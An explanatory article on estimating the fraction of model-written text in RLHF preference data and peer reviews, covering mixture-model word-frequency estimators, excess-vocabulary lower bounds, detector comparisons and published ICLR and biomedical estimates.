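# Estimating how much of a human feedback dataset was written by language models

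## Why estimate a fraction instead of judging each item

Human feedback data records what people think of the output of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers use it to adjust those models towards answers that people like, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who supply the data are called raters, and many are paid through a data vendor or a crowdsourcing platform. Since chatbots became common, a rater can easily give the task to a chatbot and submit its answer. Buyers of the data would like to know how often that happened. Statistical methods can estimate what share of a dataset came from a model without deciding whether a model wrote any particular answer.

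### From a rater's choice to a reward model

The basic item of human feedback is the preference label. A rater reads a prompt and two responses and records which is better. Often the rater also writes a short reason for the choice, called the rationale. Some projects also ask for longer free text, such as a full answer to a prompt for the model to imitate.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of this kind that the chip maker NVIDIA commissioned and released. Raters placed each pair of responses on a six-step scale, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or marked both responses as invalid. They then justified their choice in one or two sentences (10 to 50 words). Three to five raters judged each of about 40,000 pairs, so the project must have gathered at least 120,000 rationales. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and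 regions took part. NVIDIA encouraged them to search the internet but forbade them to use language models.

These labels are valuable because nobody knows how to write down a formula for a good answer. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts it, preference data serves as a proxy for a reward that developers cannot specify directly. The tool that turns the labels into a usable reward is the reward model. It is usually a language model with one extra layer, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, r. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, links two such numbers to a probability:

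P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The formula depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the result. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of one gives about 73%, and a gap of two gives about 88%.

Training adjusts the network's scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all the pairs. A pair's loss is about 0.13 if the network scores the chosen response two points above the rejected one, and about 2.13 if the order is reversed, so the training step makes a much larger correction in the second case. The formula has no term for who made the choice, so a label that a rater copied from a chatbot affects the scores in the same way as a considered human judgement.

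It also has no term for the rationale. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) tried to use the rationales from an earlier NVIDIA dataset by training a model to write out the reason and then name the better response. That model scored 88.1 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained on the same raters' choices scored 91.5. So the usual method learns from the choices and doesn't use the rationales. This is awkward for an auditor, because a model's writing style would show in the rationales.

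Once trained, the reward model takes the place of the raters. A language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards responses with higher scores. Developers also use the reward model to choose the best of several responses to a prompt. When Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model against one of the HelpSteer3 reward models, its score on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts, rose from 62.4 to 87.0. A few tens of thousands of human choices can thus influence how a model answers far more questions than any rater saw, and any flaws in those choices may affect its answers too.

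### Why buyers want people, and the case against insisting on it

The simplest reason to care is price. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a language model's label costs less than a cent. A buyer who pays for human labels but receives a chatbot's could have generated model labels in-house for a hundredth of the cost, and would then have known which model and instructions produced them. The price gap also gives raters a reason to use a model, and *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that many crowd workers already do.

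When language models label data, they are known to favour their own responses and those of models trained to resemble them. Wang and colleagues give this as one reason for paying people to do the labelling instead. They add that a commercial model's terms of use can restrict what a buyer may do with data it labelled. If the model was used covertly, the buyer doesn't know that such terms might apply. They also note that GPT-4, which had labelled some popular datasets, reached only 86.0% on RewardBench, but this argument concerns one model and becomes weaker as models improve.

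A more lasting concern is that models and people judge answers by different criteria. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that model and human judges differed substantially in their preferences between long answers with citations. The differences depended on the data. In some cases citations seemed to influence both similarly, while in others the models relied on superficial features such as the length of the response or the year of the cited work. As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human data as "high-noise and low-bias" and synthetic preference data as the reverse. Human raters make many errors, but these partly cancel out. A model makes fewer but tends to repeat them, and a reward model can learn a repeated error as though it were a preference.

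The best argument on the other side is that human labels are noisy. In the raw labels of HelpSteer2-Preference, agreement between raters was 0.489, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It reached 0.878 only after Wang and colleagues dropped outlying judgements and contested pairs. *TaP* (2025), which presents a method for generating preference data automatically, reports that on a sample of 300 prompts, human raters agreed with one another in nearly 80% of cases and language models did so in more than 90%. Agreement is weak evidence of quality here, since judges who share a bias will also agree. But in the same test, people and models agreed with each other about 80% of the time, and up to 90% in one comparison, which is evidence against the idea that model labels are worthless.

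*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of having people check preference data, two of them with help from language models. The additional data was used to improve a reward model that initially averaged 71.0 across several benchmarks. When raters saw only the conversation and the two responses, the score rose by 0.4 points. It rose by 1.1 when they also had model-written notes on the task and on what a good answer needed, and by 3.2 under the full protocol, which allowed search engines and frontier language models. In a separate comparison, filtering by language models alone added 0.1, though the paper acknowledges that its model judges may have been too weak. The paper calls the result "human annotation" despite the models' help, and its protocol required raters to make the final judgement themselves and prohibited them from leaving the labelling entirely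 to a model.

NVIDIA's rules would have excluded that work, though Skywork's results suggest it was the most useful of all. What counts as "human data" therefore depends on the contract. Under any contract, a buyer can object if raters who were supposed to judge used a model's judgment instead and didn't disclose it. The objection is strongest when the purpose is to learn what people think. Zhang and colleagues observe that model-assisted answers may sometimes be more accurate or coherent than human ones and still undermine an effort to collect diverse and authentic opinions.

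### Why counting is easier than identifying

Item-level detection, the obvious way to find substituted answers, means deciding whether a model produced each text or label. This is hard for short texts, as simple arithmetic shows.

Suppose a model wrote 5,000 of the 50,000 sentences in a dataset. Some word is ten times as common in model text, appearing in one of every 100 model sentences and one of every 1,000 human sentences. It will then appear in about 50 model sentences and 45 human ones. A reviewer who flags every sentence containing the word will be wrong nearly half the time, and will miss the other 4,950 or so model sentences.

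If people had written every sentence, the expected total count of the word would be 50, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 95 is more than six standard deviations above that. Each extra percentage point of model text adds about 4.5 occurrences, so the surplus of 45 corresponds to a share of 10%, and random variation in the count gives a 95% interval from roughly 6% to 14%. Combining hundreds of words instead of using just one narrows the interval a good deal. With only 500 sentences, the expected counts for no model text and 10% model text would be 0.5 and 0.95, which are too close to tell apart.

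Some words are much more common in model writing than in human writing. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) compared peer reviews for a machine learning conference from before and after the release of ChatGPT. In the 2024 reviews, "commendable" was 9.8 times as likely to occur in a sentence as before, "intricate" 11.2 times and "meticulous" 34.7 times. People presumably still wrote most of those reviews, so the difference between pure model text and pure human text should be even larger. If a model wrote a tenth of the sentences and human habits stayed the same, a word would have to be about 90 times as common in model writing as in human writing to become ten times as common overall.

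If you run a detector over every item and count the positives, the count includes the detector's errors. Liang and colleagues compared methods on test sets with a known share of model text. The best of the three detectors they tested was off by up to 6.2 percentage points, while an estimate from word use was off by up to 1.8. On reviews from other conferences, the largest errors were 11.2 and 2.4 points.

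A dataset-level estimate also has a practical advantage: it can be made without accusing any individual rater. A rater wrongly flagged by a detector may lose pay, and Liang and colleagues note that many detectors are biased against writers of less dominant varieties of a language. The drawback is that a buyer who learns that a tenth of the rationales came from a model still doesn't know which ones to delete.

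### The mixture model

The reasoning in the example has a general form. Let the contamination fraction, α, be the share of a dataset's units that a language model produced or substantially rewrote. A unit may be a sentence, an answer, a label or a rater, and an estimate means little until one knows which. Let P(x) be the probability that a human rater writes the sentence x, and Q(x) the probability that a model does. The mixture model then assumes that the sentences in the dataset follow the distribution

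(1 − α)P + αQ.

In words: for each sentence, imagine a biased coin that comes up "model" with probability α. Depending on the result, the sentence comes from the model's way of writing or from the human one. The auditor sees the sentences and never the coin. For a single word, which appears in a share p of human sentences and a share q of model sentences, the model predicts that it will appear in a share f = (1 − α)p + αq of the whole dataset. Solving for α gives

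α = (f − p) / (q − p).

In the example, f is 95 in 50,000, or 0.0019, so α = (0.0019 − 0.001) / (0.01 − 0.001) = 0.1. This calculation doesn't require the auditor to judge whether any particular sentence came from a model. But the auditor does have to measure p and q on reference corpora, which are collections of text of known origin, one written by humans and one by a model. If the raters write differently from the people in the human corpus, or use a different chatbot from the one behind the model corpus, the estimate will be off no matter how many sentences there are.

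The model also assumes that either a person or a language model wrote each sentence, although a rater may draft a sentence and let a chatbot polish it. It treats sentences as independent draws, so it cannot distinguish a dataset in which a tenth of the raters pasted everything from one in which every rater pasted a tenth of their sentences. Both datasets have the same sentence-level α, but they call for quite different responses from the vendor.

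### Certification and harm

A buyer with a good estimate for the rationales in a preference dataset still cannot certify the preference labels as human. A rater might choose honestly and have a chatbot write up the reason, or ask a chatbot which response is better and then type a reason in their own words. The contamination fraction of the labels can therefore differ from that of the rationales, and only the labels enter the Bradley–Terry loss. The labels are also hard to audit. A choice between two responses holds at most one bit of information, and as Zhang and colleagues point out, methods that look for statistical differences in writing style cannot be applied to it.

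Even with a perfect estimate for the labels, the buyer would still need to know how large α must be before the reward model changes materially. The number of altered labels isn't enough to determine this. At the 80% agreement between people and models in *TaP*, replacing a tenth of the labels with a model's would alter about 2% of the recorded choices. Human raters also agreed with one another only about 80% of the time, so replacing the same tenth with a second person's labels would alter about as many, and no buyer would consider those labels contamination. If the model's labels do more damage, it must be because its disagreements with people lean in a consistent direction.

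## Estimating the fraction from word frequencies

The formula α = (f − p) / (q − p) estimates the contamination fraction from the frequency of one word. Liang and colleagues apply the same idea to every adjective in a dataset at once, using maximum likelihood, which picks the value of α that makes the observed sentences most probable. For a single word, this gives the same answer as the formula.

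### One word

Suppose a word appears in 1.0% of human sentences and 5.0% of model sentences. An auditor finds it in 140 of the 10,000 sentences in a dataset, or 1.4%. The formula gives α = 0.4 / 4.0 = 10%.

Maximum likelihood gives the same estimate by choosing the share of model sentences, α, that makes the observed count most probable. Each sentence contains the word with probability 0.01(1 − α) + 0.05α, which is 1.0% at α = 0, 1.4% at α = 10% and 1.8% at α = 20%. A count of 140 is about 1,300 times as probable at α = 10% as at α = 0, and about 130 times as probable at α = 10% as at α = 20%. The probability is highest at α = 10% because the predicted frequency there equals the observed one.

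The count would vary by about 12 from one sample of 10,000 sentences to another, or about 0.12 percentage points of f. Dividing this by the 4.0-point difference between q and p gives a standard error of about 2.9 points, and so a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 16%. Four times as many sentences would halve the standard error. The interval reflects only sampling error, not any error in the 1.0% and 5.0% figures.

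Maximum likelihood can also be understood as adding up each sentence's chance of having been written by a model. At α = 10%, that chance is 36% for a sentence that contains the word and 9.6% for one that doesn't. The 140 sentences with the word contribute 140 × 0.357 = 50, and the 9,860 without it contribute 9,860 × 0.0963 = 950, for a total of 1,000 model sentences, or 10%. The same holds for any number of words. Unless the best α is 0 or 1, it equals the average of these chances, computed at that α. A detector that flagged only sentences with a chance above one half would flag none of the 10,000 sentences and give an estimate of zero.

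### From one word to every adjective

The auditor first needs the two reference corpora. For the human corpus, Liang and colleagues took 40,132 reviews, all written before ChatGPT's release, from the 2018 to 2022 editions of ICLR, a large machine learning conference. For the model corpus, they gave GPT-4 the text of a paper and asked it for a review with the usual headings. They used the June 2023 version because it was the one available when the reviews under study were written. An auditor of preference data would similarly give a chatbot the rater's guidelines, the prompt and the two responses, and ask for a rationale.

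Next comes counting. For each adjective t, p(t) is the share of human sentences that contain it and q(t) is the share of model sentences that do. From these the method computes how probable a whole sentence x would be if a person had written it:

P(x) = [product of p(t) over the adjectives in x] × [product of 1 − p(t) over the adjectives not in x].

Q(x) is the same expression with q in place of p. For example, the vocabulary might be just two adjectives, "clear" and "concise", each of which appears in 1% of human sentences and 5% of model sentences. A sentence with both has P = 0.0001 and Q = 0.0025, so it is 25 times as probable from a model as from a person. With only one of them the ratio is 4.8, and with neither it is 0.92, so the absence of both words is slight evidence that a person wrote the sentence.

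The last step is to find the α that maximises

Σ log((1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x)),

where the sum runs over all the sentences in the dataset. The logarithm turns a product of thousands of tiny numbers into a manageable sum. As a function of α the sum has a single peak, so a computer finds it quickly.

If 25 words were each as informative as the one in the example and occurred independently, the standard error would fall from 2.9 points to about 0.6. Liang and colleagues also prove that the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of sentences if the auditor knows P and Q exactly. But their theorem is of little use for planning an audit, because it depends on a constant that measures how different P and Q are for the least informative sentence. In the one-word example, where most sentences lack the word, that constant is so small that the theorem's upper bound on the error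 exceeds 100 percentage points.

Multiplying the probabilities of separate words wrongly assumes that they occur independently. People who write "clear", for example, often follow it with "and concise". Suppose the pair appears in 0.5% of human sentences and 2.5% of model sentences. A sentence with both words is then only five times as probable from a model, but the formula gives 25 because it counts nearly the same evidence twice. Whether such errors push the estimate up or down depends on which words go together and in whose writing. The error therefore has to be measured, which a test on real sentences does because they contain whatever dependence exists between words.

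An adjective that never occurs in the human corpus has p(t) = 0, so a single occurrence in the dataset would rule out a human author for that sentence. The auditor has to drop such words or give them a small positive probability.

### Sentences, adjectives and presence

Liang and colleagues treat the sentence as the unit because they think a reviewer is more likely to generate part of a review than all of it. They also write that sentences give slightly better accuracy than whole reviews, but their results barely support this. The largest errors on their three main test sets were 1.7, 1.9 and 2.4 points with sentences, and 1.7, 2.1 and 1.1 with whole reviews. The first reason is better, though it matters less for preference rationales, which may be only a sentence or two long. One drawback of using sentences is that many contain no adjective that helps distinguish model text from human text,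 so each contributes little to the estimate.

The restriction to adjectives is meant to separate style from topic. The use of a noun such as "transformer" depends more on the paper under review than on who wrote the review. For the same reason, Liang and colleagues removed technical terms that authors had listed as keywords. Other parts of speech did worse on the same test sets, with largest errors of 4.7 points for verbs, 5.1 for adverbs and 5.8 for nouns. The choice also affects estimates on real data. For the ICLR 2024 reviews, the estimate was 10.6% with adjectives, 9.1% with adverbs and 13.5% with verbs. That spread is far wider than the paper's sampling error of ±0.2 points, so an auditor who reports results from only one vocabulary will understate the uncertainty.

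Finally, the method records whether a word appears, not how often. Multiplying in a probability for every word gives long texts very small likelihoods. Recording only presence reduces this effect, because long texts repeat words. It also discards information about repetition, but the loss is small at the sentence level, since people rarely use the same adjective twice in a sentence.

### Testing the estimator on known mixtures

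Liang and colleagues tested the estimator on seeded mixtures, which are datasets that combine known human text and known model text in chosen proportions. The human text came from reviews for ICLR 2023, NeurIPS 2022 (another large machine learning conference) and CoRL 2022 (a smaller one on robot learning), which they had kept out of the reference corpus. The true share of model text ranged from 0 to 25%. They also ran several item-level detectors on the same mixtures and used the share of sentences each detector flagged as its estimate. The best detector was a version of BERT, an older and smaller language model, that they had trained on the same reference text. The table gives some of the results, in percent.

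| True share | Words, ICLR | Words, NeurIPS | Words, CoRL | BERT, ICLR | BERT, NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 6.2 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 11.0 | 10.9 | 8.0 | 6.1 |
| 15 | 14.7 | 15.4 | 15.0 | 11.6 | 8.6 |
| 20 | 19.0 | 19.8 | 19.1 | 15.3 | 11.3 |
| 25 | 23.3 | 24.1 | 23.2 | 18.8 | 13.8 |

The maximum errors given earlier for word use and for the best detector come from these tests. BERT was trained on earlier ICLR reviews and had its largest error on NeurIPS reviews, which were not in its training data. The ready-made detectors were useless here. Whatever the true share, RADAR labelled about 99% of sentences as model-written, and Deepfake Text Detect never labelled more than 0.3%.

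The word estimator overestimates low shares and underestimates high ones on all three conferences. For ICLR, the paper's 95% intervals miss the true value in seven of the eleven mixtures because they account for sampling variation but not for this small systematic bias. The bias matters to a buyer who expects a share near zero, since an estimate of 1.6% on ICLR reviews corresponds to a true share of zero. Plotted against the true shares, the estimates lie almost on a straight line, so an auditor can run the same test on their own kind of data and use the resulting line to correct their estimate.

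The comparison with BERT is a little unfair, because a detector's count can be corrected in the same way. BERT's estimates on ICLR also lie close to a straight line, and correcting for it removes nearly all of their error. On NeurIPS, where the true fraction is 25%, the correction only raises BERT's estimate from 13.8% to about 18%. Applying the ICLR line to the word estimator's 24.1% gives about 26%. So the real advantage of word frequencies in this test is that they were more accurate on a conference with no reference text.

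The methods also differed in how much computation they need. The word estimator needs about 68 arithmetic operations per sentence and BERT about 2.7 billion, roughly 40 million times as many. This difference would rarely matter in an audit, because a modern graphics card can run BERT over 120,000 short rationales in a few minutes at most. It matters more when repeating the calculation on thousands of random resamples of the data, which is how Liang and colleagues obtained their intervals.

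### Does it still work on newer models?

These results are from 2024, for models that few raters would now choose. Liang and colleagues also tested LLaMA-2 and Claude 2.1, building a separate model corpus for each, and the estimates again followed the true shares. But when the mixture contained no model text, the estimate was 4.2% with the Claude corpus and 2.8% with the LLaMA-2 corpus. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, Liang's 2026 doctoral dissertation, adds tests on consumer complaints, job postings and press releases, with errors below 3.3 percentage points for corporate press releases. This is good evidence that the method works on other kinds of writing. For peer reviews, the dissertation's tests of other models are still those with GPT-3.5, LLaMA-2 and Claude 2.1.

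The words that models use most heavily have changed since then. In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) had models released up to December 2025 rewrite 2,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. Newer models had stopped using "delve" and "intricate", two words that earlier studies used as signs of ChatGPT. Most of the models used "furthermore" heavily, but GPT-5 nano did not. Suppose the word in the one-word example now appears in 2% of model sentences instead of 5%. If models wrote 10% of the sentences in the dataset, the word would appear in 1.1% of them, and an auditor who still used the old figure would estimate the models' share at 2.5%.

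That is a reason not to borrow word frequencies, but borrowing is common. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) studies peer review using word frequencies from computer science abstracts published before November 2023 and from model paraphrases of them. These frequencies are old and come from a different kind of text. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) applies frequencies from biology preprints to published biomedical papers, which are a closer match. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) supports its use of the estimator by citing an error below 3.5% in earlier tests. Those tests are weak evidence of the estimator's accuracy on text from later chatbots, but an auditor can easily repeat them with current ones.

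Raters may also use several chatbots. The mixture model allows for this, since Q can be an average over models, but the auditor has to guess the weights. Geng and colleagues instead estimate the weights by dividing each word's observed frequency by the frequency that its trend before ChatGPT would predict. They then look for the combination of human writing and various models, under various instructions, that best reproduces these ratios across many words, with weights that add up to one. The weights on individual models are probably unreliable, since classifiers struggled to tell which model had written a text. But a buyer mostly cares about the models' total weight, which should be easier to estimate as long as the models resemble one another more than they resemble people.

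In *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects*, Koshiba and Ida-Kimura (2026) followed the corpus-building steps of Liang's group for Japanese grant abstracts but trained a Japanese version of BERT instead of using word frequencies. They object that word frequencies ignore word order and that Japanese text needs its own preparation. On abstracts held out of training, their classifier wrongly flagged 278 of 49,683 human texts and missed 149 of 98,962 model texts. Classifying texts individually can therefore work very well when they are as long as an abstract. But the same two models wrote the training and test texts, and nobody knows which models the grant applicants used.

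### A lower bound without a model corpus

The model corpus is the weakest part of the likelihood method. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) point out that two groups that generated their own model text estimated 35% and 18% for computer science abstracts from early 2024. Holzwarth et al. attribute the difference to the choice of models and instructions.

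Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, avoid the problem by not generating any text. Their method comes from studies of excess deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic, which compared the number of deaths with the number expected from earlier years. They compared the share of abstracts containing a given word in 2024 with the share expected from earlier years, using 15.1 million abstracts from PubMed, an index of biomedical research. To calculate the expected share, they extended the trend of 2021 and 2022 in a straight line to 2024. They left out 2023 because chatbots might already have affected it.

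The rise above the expected value puts a floor under α. Rearranged, the mixture formula for a single word says that

f − p = α(q − p).

Nobody has measured q, the share of model-assisted abstracts that contain the word. But it is a share, so it can't be more than 1, and q − p can't be more than 1 − p. When f is above p, it follows that

α ≥ (f − p) / (1 − p) ≥ f − p.

Kobak and colleagues use the simpler bound, f − p. The share of 2024 abstracts containing the word "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than its trend predicted, so models must have processed at least 5.2% of the abstracts. This assumes only that the trend correctly predicts what people would have written by themselves.

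One word gives a weak bound, because a model leaves most words out of most texts. In the one-word example, the bound is 1.4 − 1.0 = 0.4%, although the true share is 10%. Kobak and colleagues therefore counted abstracts that contained at least one word from a set. They started with 379 style words whose use had jumped in 2024. A set of 291 rare ones gave a gap of 13.6 points, and a separate set of ten common ones, including "crucial", "insights" and "notably", gave 13.4. They averaged the two and concluded that models had processed at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts. With about 1.5 million new papers a year, that is at least 200,000 abstracts.

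Kobak and colleagues applied the method to earlier years to check whether ordinary changes in vocabulary could also break the trend. From 2013 to 2019, no word rose more than one percentage point above expectation. The pandemic produced large jumps, but almost all were in words about its subject matter, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir". The words that jumped in 2024 were nearly all style words, and two thirds of those were verbs, which a change in topic can't easily explain. People may also have started using words that models use often in their own unaided writing, which the method would count as model use. Kobak and colleagues expect this effect to be much smaller and slower.

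The method is harder to apply to preference data than to abstracts. It needs several years of comparable text from before chatbots, and a project that began in 2025 has none. A change in the rating guidelines could also raise a word's frequency, if raters repeat the guidelines' vocabulary in their reasons. Picking the words that rose most and then measuring their rise in the same data also tends to overstate the increase. The effect is small with more than a million abstracts a year, because random variation is tiny compared with a gap of five points. But in a set of 5,000 rationales, the frequency of a word that appears in a tenth of them has a standard error of 0.4 points, and the largest rise among several thousand such words could be 1.5 points by chance. An auditor can avoid this by choosing the words from one half of the data and measuring them in the other, or by using a published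 list.

### Turning the bound into an estimate

Holzwarth and colleagues, two of whom worked on the earlier study, use the tighter bound (f − p) / (1 − p), where f is the observed share of texts containing a marker word and p is the share predicted by the trend. If the trend predicts that 40% of texts will lack marker words, but only 20% do, then models must have touched at least half of the texts. In biomedical abstracts from December 2025, the word "these" appeared in 50% of texts, compared with an expected 33%. Dividing the 17-point gap by 67% raises the bound to 25%.

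They then look for a set of words so broad that almost every model-assisted text contains at least one. For such a set, q is close to 1 and the bound is close to α. But most human texts also contain at least one of these words, which makes the bound sensitive to small errors in the expected frequency. If that frequency is 95%, a one-point error in it moves an estimate of 50% by about ten points. Holzwarth and colleagues discard sets whose standard error is above 2.5 points and take the highest bound among the rest as their estimate of α.

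On simulated data with 100,000 texts a year, this method recovered the true share to within two percentage points. But the simulation favoured the method, because it drew each word independently and gave all the model texts the same word rates. In real texts, marker words cluster, and an author who asks a chatbot to fix one paragraph will end up with fewer of them than an author who pastes a whole section, so q may stay well below 1. In that case the result is still a lower bound rather than an estimate.

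The results are much higher than the earlier ones. For abstracts from 2024, the method gives 31%, compared with 13.5% from a different collection of papers. For full papers, it gives 77% for all of 2025 and 89% for December. These are percentages of papers in which a model had some part in the writing, not percentages of sentences written by models. When Holzwarth and colleagues used random passages of 255 words instead, the December figure was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections.

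Rationales are shorter still. Suppose that 30% of human rationales and 80% of model ones contain a word from some list, and that the true model-written share is 10%. Then 35% of all rationales in the dataset would contain a listed word. The simple lower bound would be 5% and the tighter one 7.1%, both too low because q, here 80%, isn't close to 1. The likelihood method would use the 80% and get 10%, if the auditor's model corpus resembles what the raters' chatbots write. Where older rationales exist, it is useful to compute both a lower bound and the likelihood estimate. If the bound is clearly above the estimate, the auditor has probably generated the wrong kind of model text, or people's own writing has moved away from its old trend.

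## Deciding what counts as model-written: the peer-review estimates

Researchers have tried these methods on peer reviews more than on any other kind of text, partly because ICLR publishes its reviews. Estimates of model use in ICLR reviews range from about 10% to more than half. Some of that range reflects growth over two years, but much of it arises because researchers differed in whether they counted sentences or whole reviews and whether they included light editing.

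### Before and after ChatGPT

Liang and colleagues ran their word-frequency estimator on reviews from four conferences and from 15 journals in the Nature portfolio. The table shows the estimated percentage of sentences that a model wrote or substantially changed. EMNLP is a conference on natural language processing.

| Venue | Last reviews before ChatGPT | First reviews after |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 1.6 (2023) | 10.6 (2024) |
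| NeurIPS | 1.9 (2022) | 9.1 (2023) |
| CoRL | 2.4 (2022) | 6.5 (2023) |
| EMNLP | no data | 16.9 (2023) |
| Nature portfolio | 1.0 (2022) | 1.6 (2023) |

The estimator gives about the same values for text that contains no model writing as it does for reviews from before ChatGPT, so those early values are not evidence of model use. Correcting the later values with the seeded mixtures for each conference gives about 10.1% for ICLR, 7.8% for NeurIPS and 4.7% for CoRL. The uncorrected NeurIPS estimates stayed between 1.4% and 1.9% for four years and then jumped to 9.1%, which a gradual change in how reviewers write is unlikely to explain.

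The EMNLP figure is the least certain, because there are no earlier EMNLP reviews to compare it with and the estimate depends heavily on which part of speech is used: 11.7% with adverbs, 16.9% with adjectives, 20.6% with verbs and 25.5% with nouns. EMNLP's estimate is higher than ICLR's with all four, so its reviewers probably used models more. Liang and colleagues suggest that specialists in language processing knew the tools earlier than others.

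Liang and colleagues report no significant increase for the Nature journals, because they consider 1.6% to be within the estimator's error when the true share is zero. The 95% intervals for 2022 and 2023 don't overlap, though, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the rise. It may reflect a little model use or a small change in vocabulary. The estimated share is still much smaller than at the conferences.

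A single figure can also hide large differences between research topics. Within ICLR 2024, the estimate was 20.9% for reviews of papers on datasets and benchmarks but 5.0% for reviews of papers on causal reasoning.

When Liang and colleagues used whole reviews as the unit, the estimates rose to 16.3% for ICLR 2024, 13.7% for NeurIPS 2023, 8.5% for CoRL 2023 and 24.0% for EMNLP 2023. An increase would be expected if many reviewers used a model for only part of a review, but some of it is error. This version of the estimator gave 3.6% for ICLR 2023, and its NeurIPS estimates rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 3.7% in 2022, even though all of those reviews predate ChatGPT.

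### How much help counts

Liang and colleagues want to measure text that a model changed beyond spell-checking or minor edits. The mixture formula doesn't exclude those smaller changes, so whether the estimator counts them depends on how much each kind of help changes a reviewer's vocabulary, and they tested two kinds.

In the proofreading test, ChatGPT corrected the typos and grammar of reviews from before its release. The estimate rose from 1.5% to 2.2% for ICLR, from 0.9% to 1.5% for NeurIPS and from 2.3% to 3.0% for CoRL. The upper end of the interval for proofread ICLR reviews is only 3.0%. If every ICLR 2024 reviewer had used ChatGPT only to proofread, the estimate should therefore have been far below 10.6%.

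The other test imitated a reviewer who jots down the main points and asks a model to write them up. A model condensed real reviews into outlines of incomplete sentences, then expanded the outlines into full reviews. Liang and colleagues mixed these with untouched human reviews in known proportions. When expanded reviews made up 10% of the ICLR mixture, the estimate was 10.6%, close to the 10.5% for reviews the model had written from the paper alone. At 25%, the two estimates were 22.7% and 23.3%.

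So the estimator counts an outline expanded by a model as entirely model-written, even if a person supplied every criticism in it. It measures who chose the words, which may not be who made the judgement. Liang and colleagues point out that expanded outlines could account for much of the increase, and word frequencies can't show whether they do. The same limit applies when a rater makes an honest choice but has a chatbot write up the reason.

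The tests cover only particular instructions, and Liang and colleagues describe them as a best-effort approximation of what reviewers do. A reviewer's own notes may also contain more finished phrases than the outlines did, and some of those would remain after a model expanded the notes. Text from requests between the two extremes, such as asking a model to make a paragraph clearer, would presumably count in part as model-written.

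### Which reviews contain more model text

An auditor can also run the estimator separately on different groups of reviews. Liang and colleagues found higher estimates for reviews submitted within three days of the deadline and for reviews whose writers rated their confidence at 2 or lower on a five-point scale. They also found higher estimates for reviewers who posted fewer replies in the discussion with authors, and for reviews without "et al.", which they used as a rough sign of a citation.

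To study similarity between reviews, the researchers converted each review into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averaged the embeddings for each paper. For each paper, they put the review closest to the average in one group and the review farthest away in another. The estimated share of model-written text was higher in the group closest to the average.

None of this shows that using a model makes reviewers less careful or less original. Overwork alone may lead a reviewer to start late, feel unsure, skip the discussion and use a chatbot. Liang and colleagues similarly note that the people who used ChatGPT might have cited less even without it. The estimator may also respond to differences in how these groups write without a model. For instance, reviewers who don't know a topic well may rely on general adjectives that are also common in model-written text. Comparing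 the same groups in reviews from before ChatGPT would reveal such a difference.

A buyer of feedback data can often use a correlation without knowing its cause. If the estimated share of model-written text is much higher in rationales that raters submitted in the last hours of a batch, the buyer knows to inspect those rationales.

### Counting whole reviews

The most widely applicable alternative is to run a detector on every review and count the results. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, did this for ICLR 2026, whose reviews became public in November 2025. Pangram is a company that sells detection software. Its detector placed each review in one of five categories: fully human-written, lightly, moderately or heavily model-edited, and fully model-generated. It put 15,899 reviews, or 21%, in the last category, and more than half of all reviews in one of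 the four that involve a model. (These figures imply a total of about 75,700 reviews, although the post also gives a round figure of 70,000.)

Pangram has a commercial interest in a high estimate. It ends the post by urging conferences and publishers to adopt AI detection, and the detector it used was due to go on general sale a few weeks later. But it published its results for the individual papers and reviews, so others can check them.

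As a negative control, Emi also reports the same detector's results on reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT. It labelled about one in 1,000 as lightly edited, one in 5,000 as moderately edited, one in 10,000 as heavily edited and none as fully generated. At those rates, about 100 of the 75,700 reviews would be false alarms, far too few to affect either headline figure. The test would be less reassuring if the detector's training data included the 2022 reviews. Emi acknowledges that the training data included some of the papers used in a similar test, but doesn't say whether it included any of the reviews.

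The control also can't show how often the detector mistakes a heavily edited review for a fully generated one, because it contained only human reviews. That error matters more for the 21% estimate. A review that a model expanded from a reviewer's outline could plausibly fall into either category.

The earlier 10.6% is a share of sentences and the 21% is a share of reviews, so the two figures don't show that model use at ICLR doubled in two years. The 10.6% includes model-written sentences in reviews that are otherwise human, while the 21% excludes those reviews. The "more than half" figure isn't comparable to the 10.6% either, because it includes light editing, which barely affects the sentence estimate.

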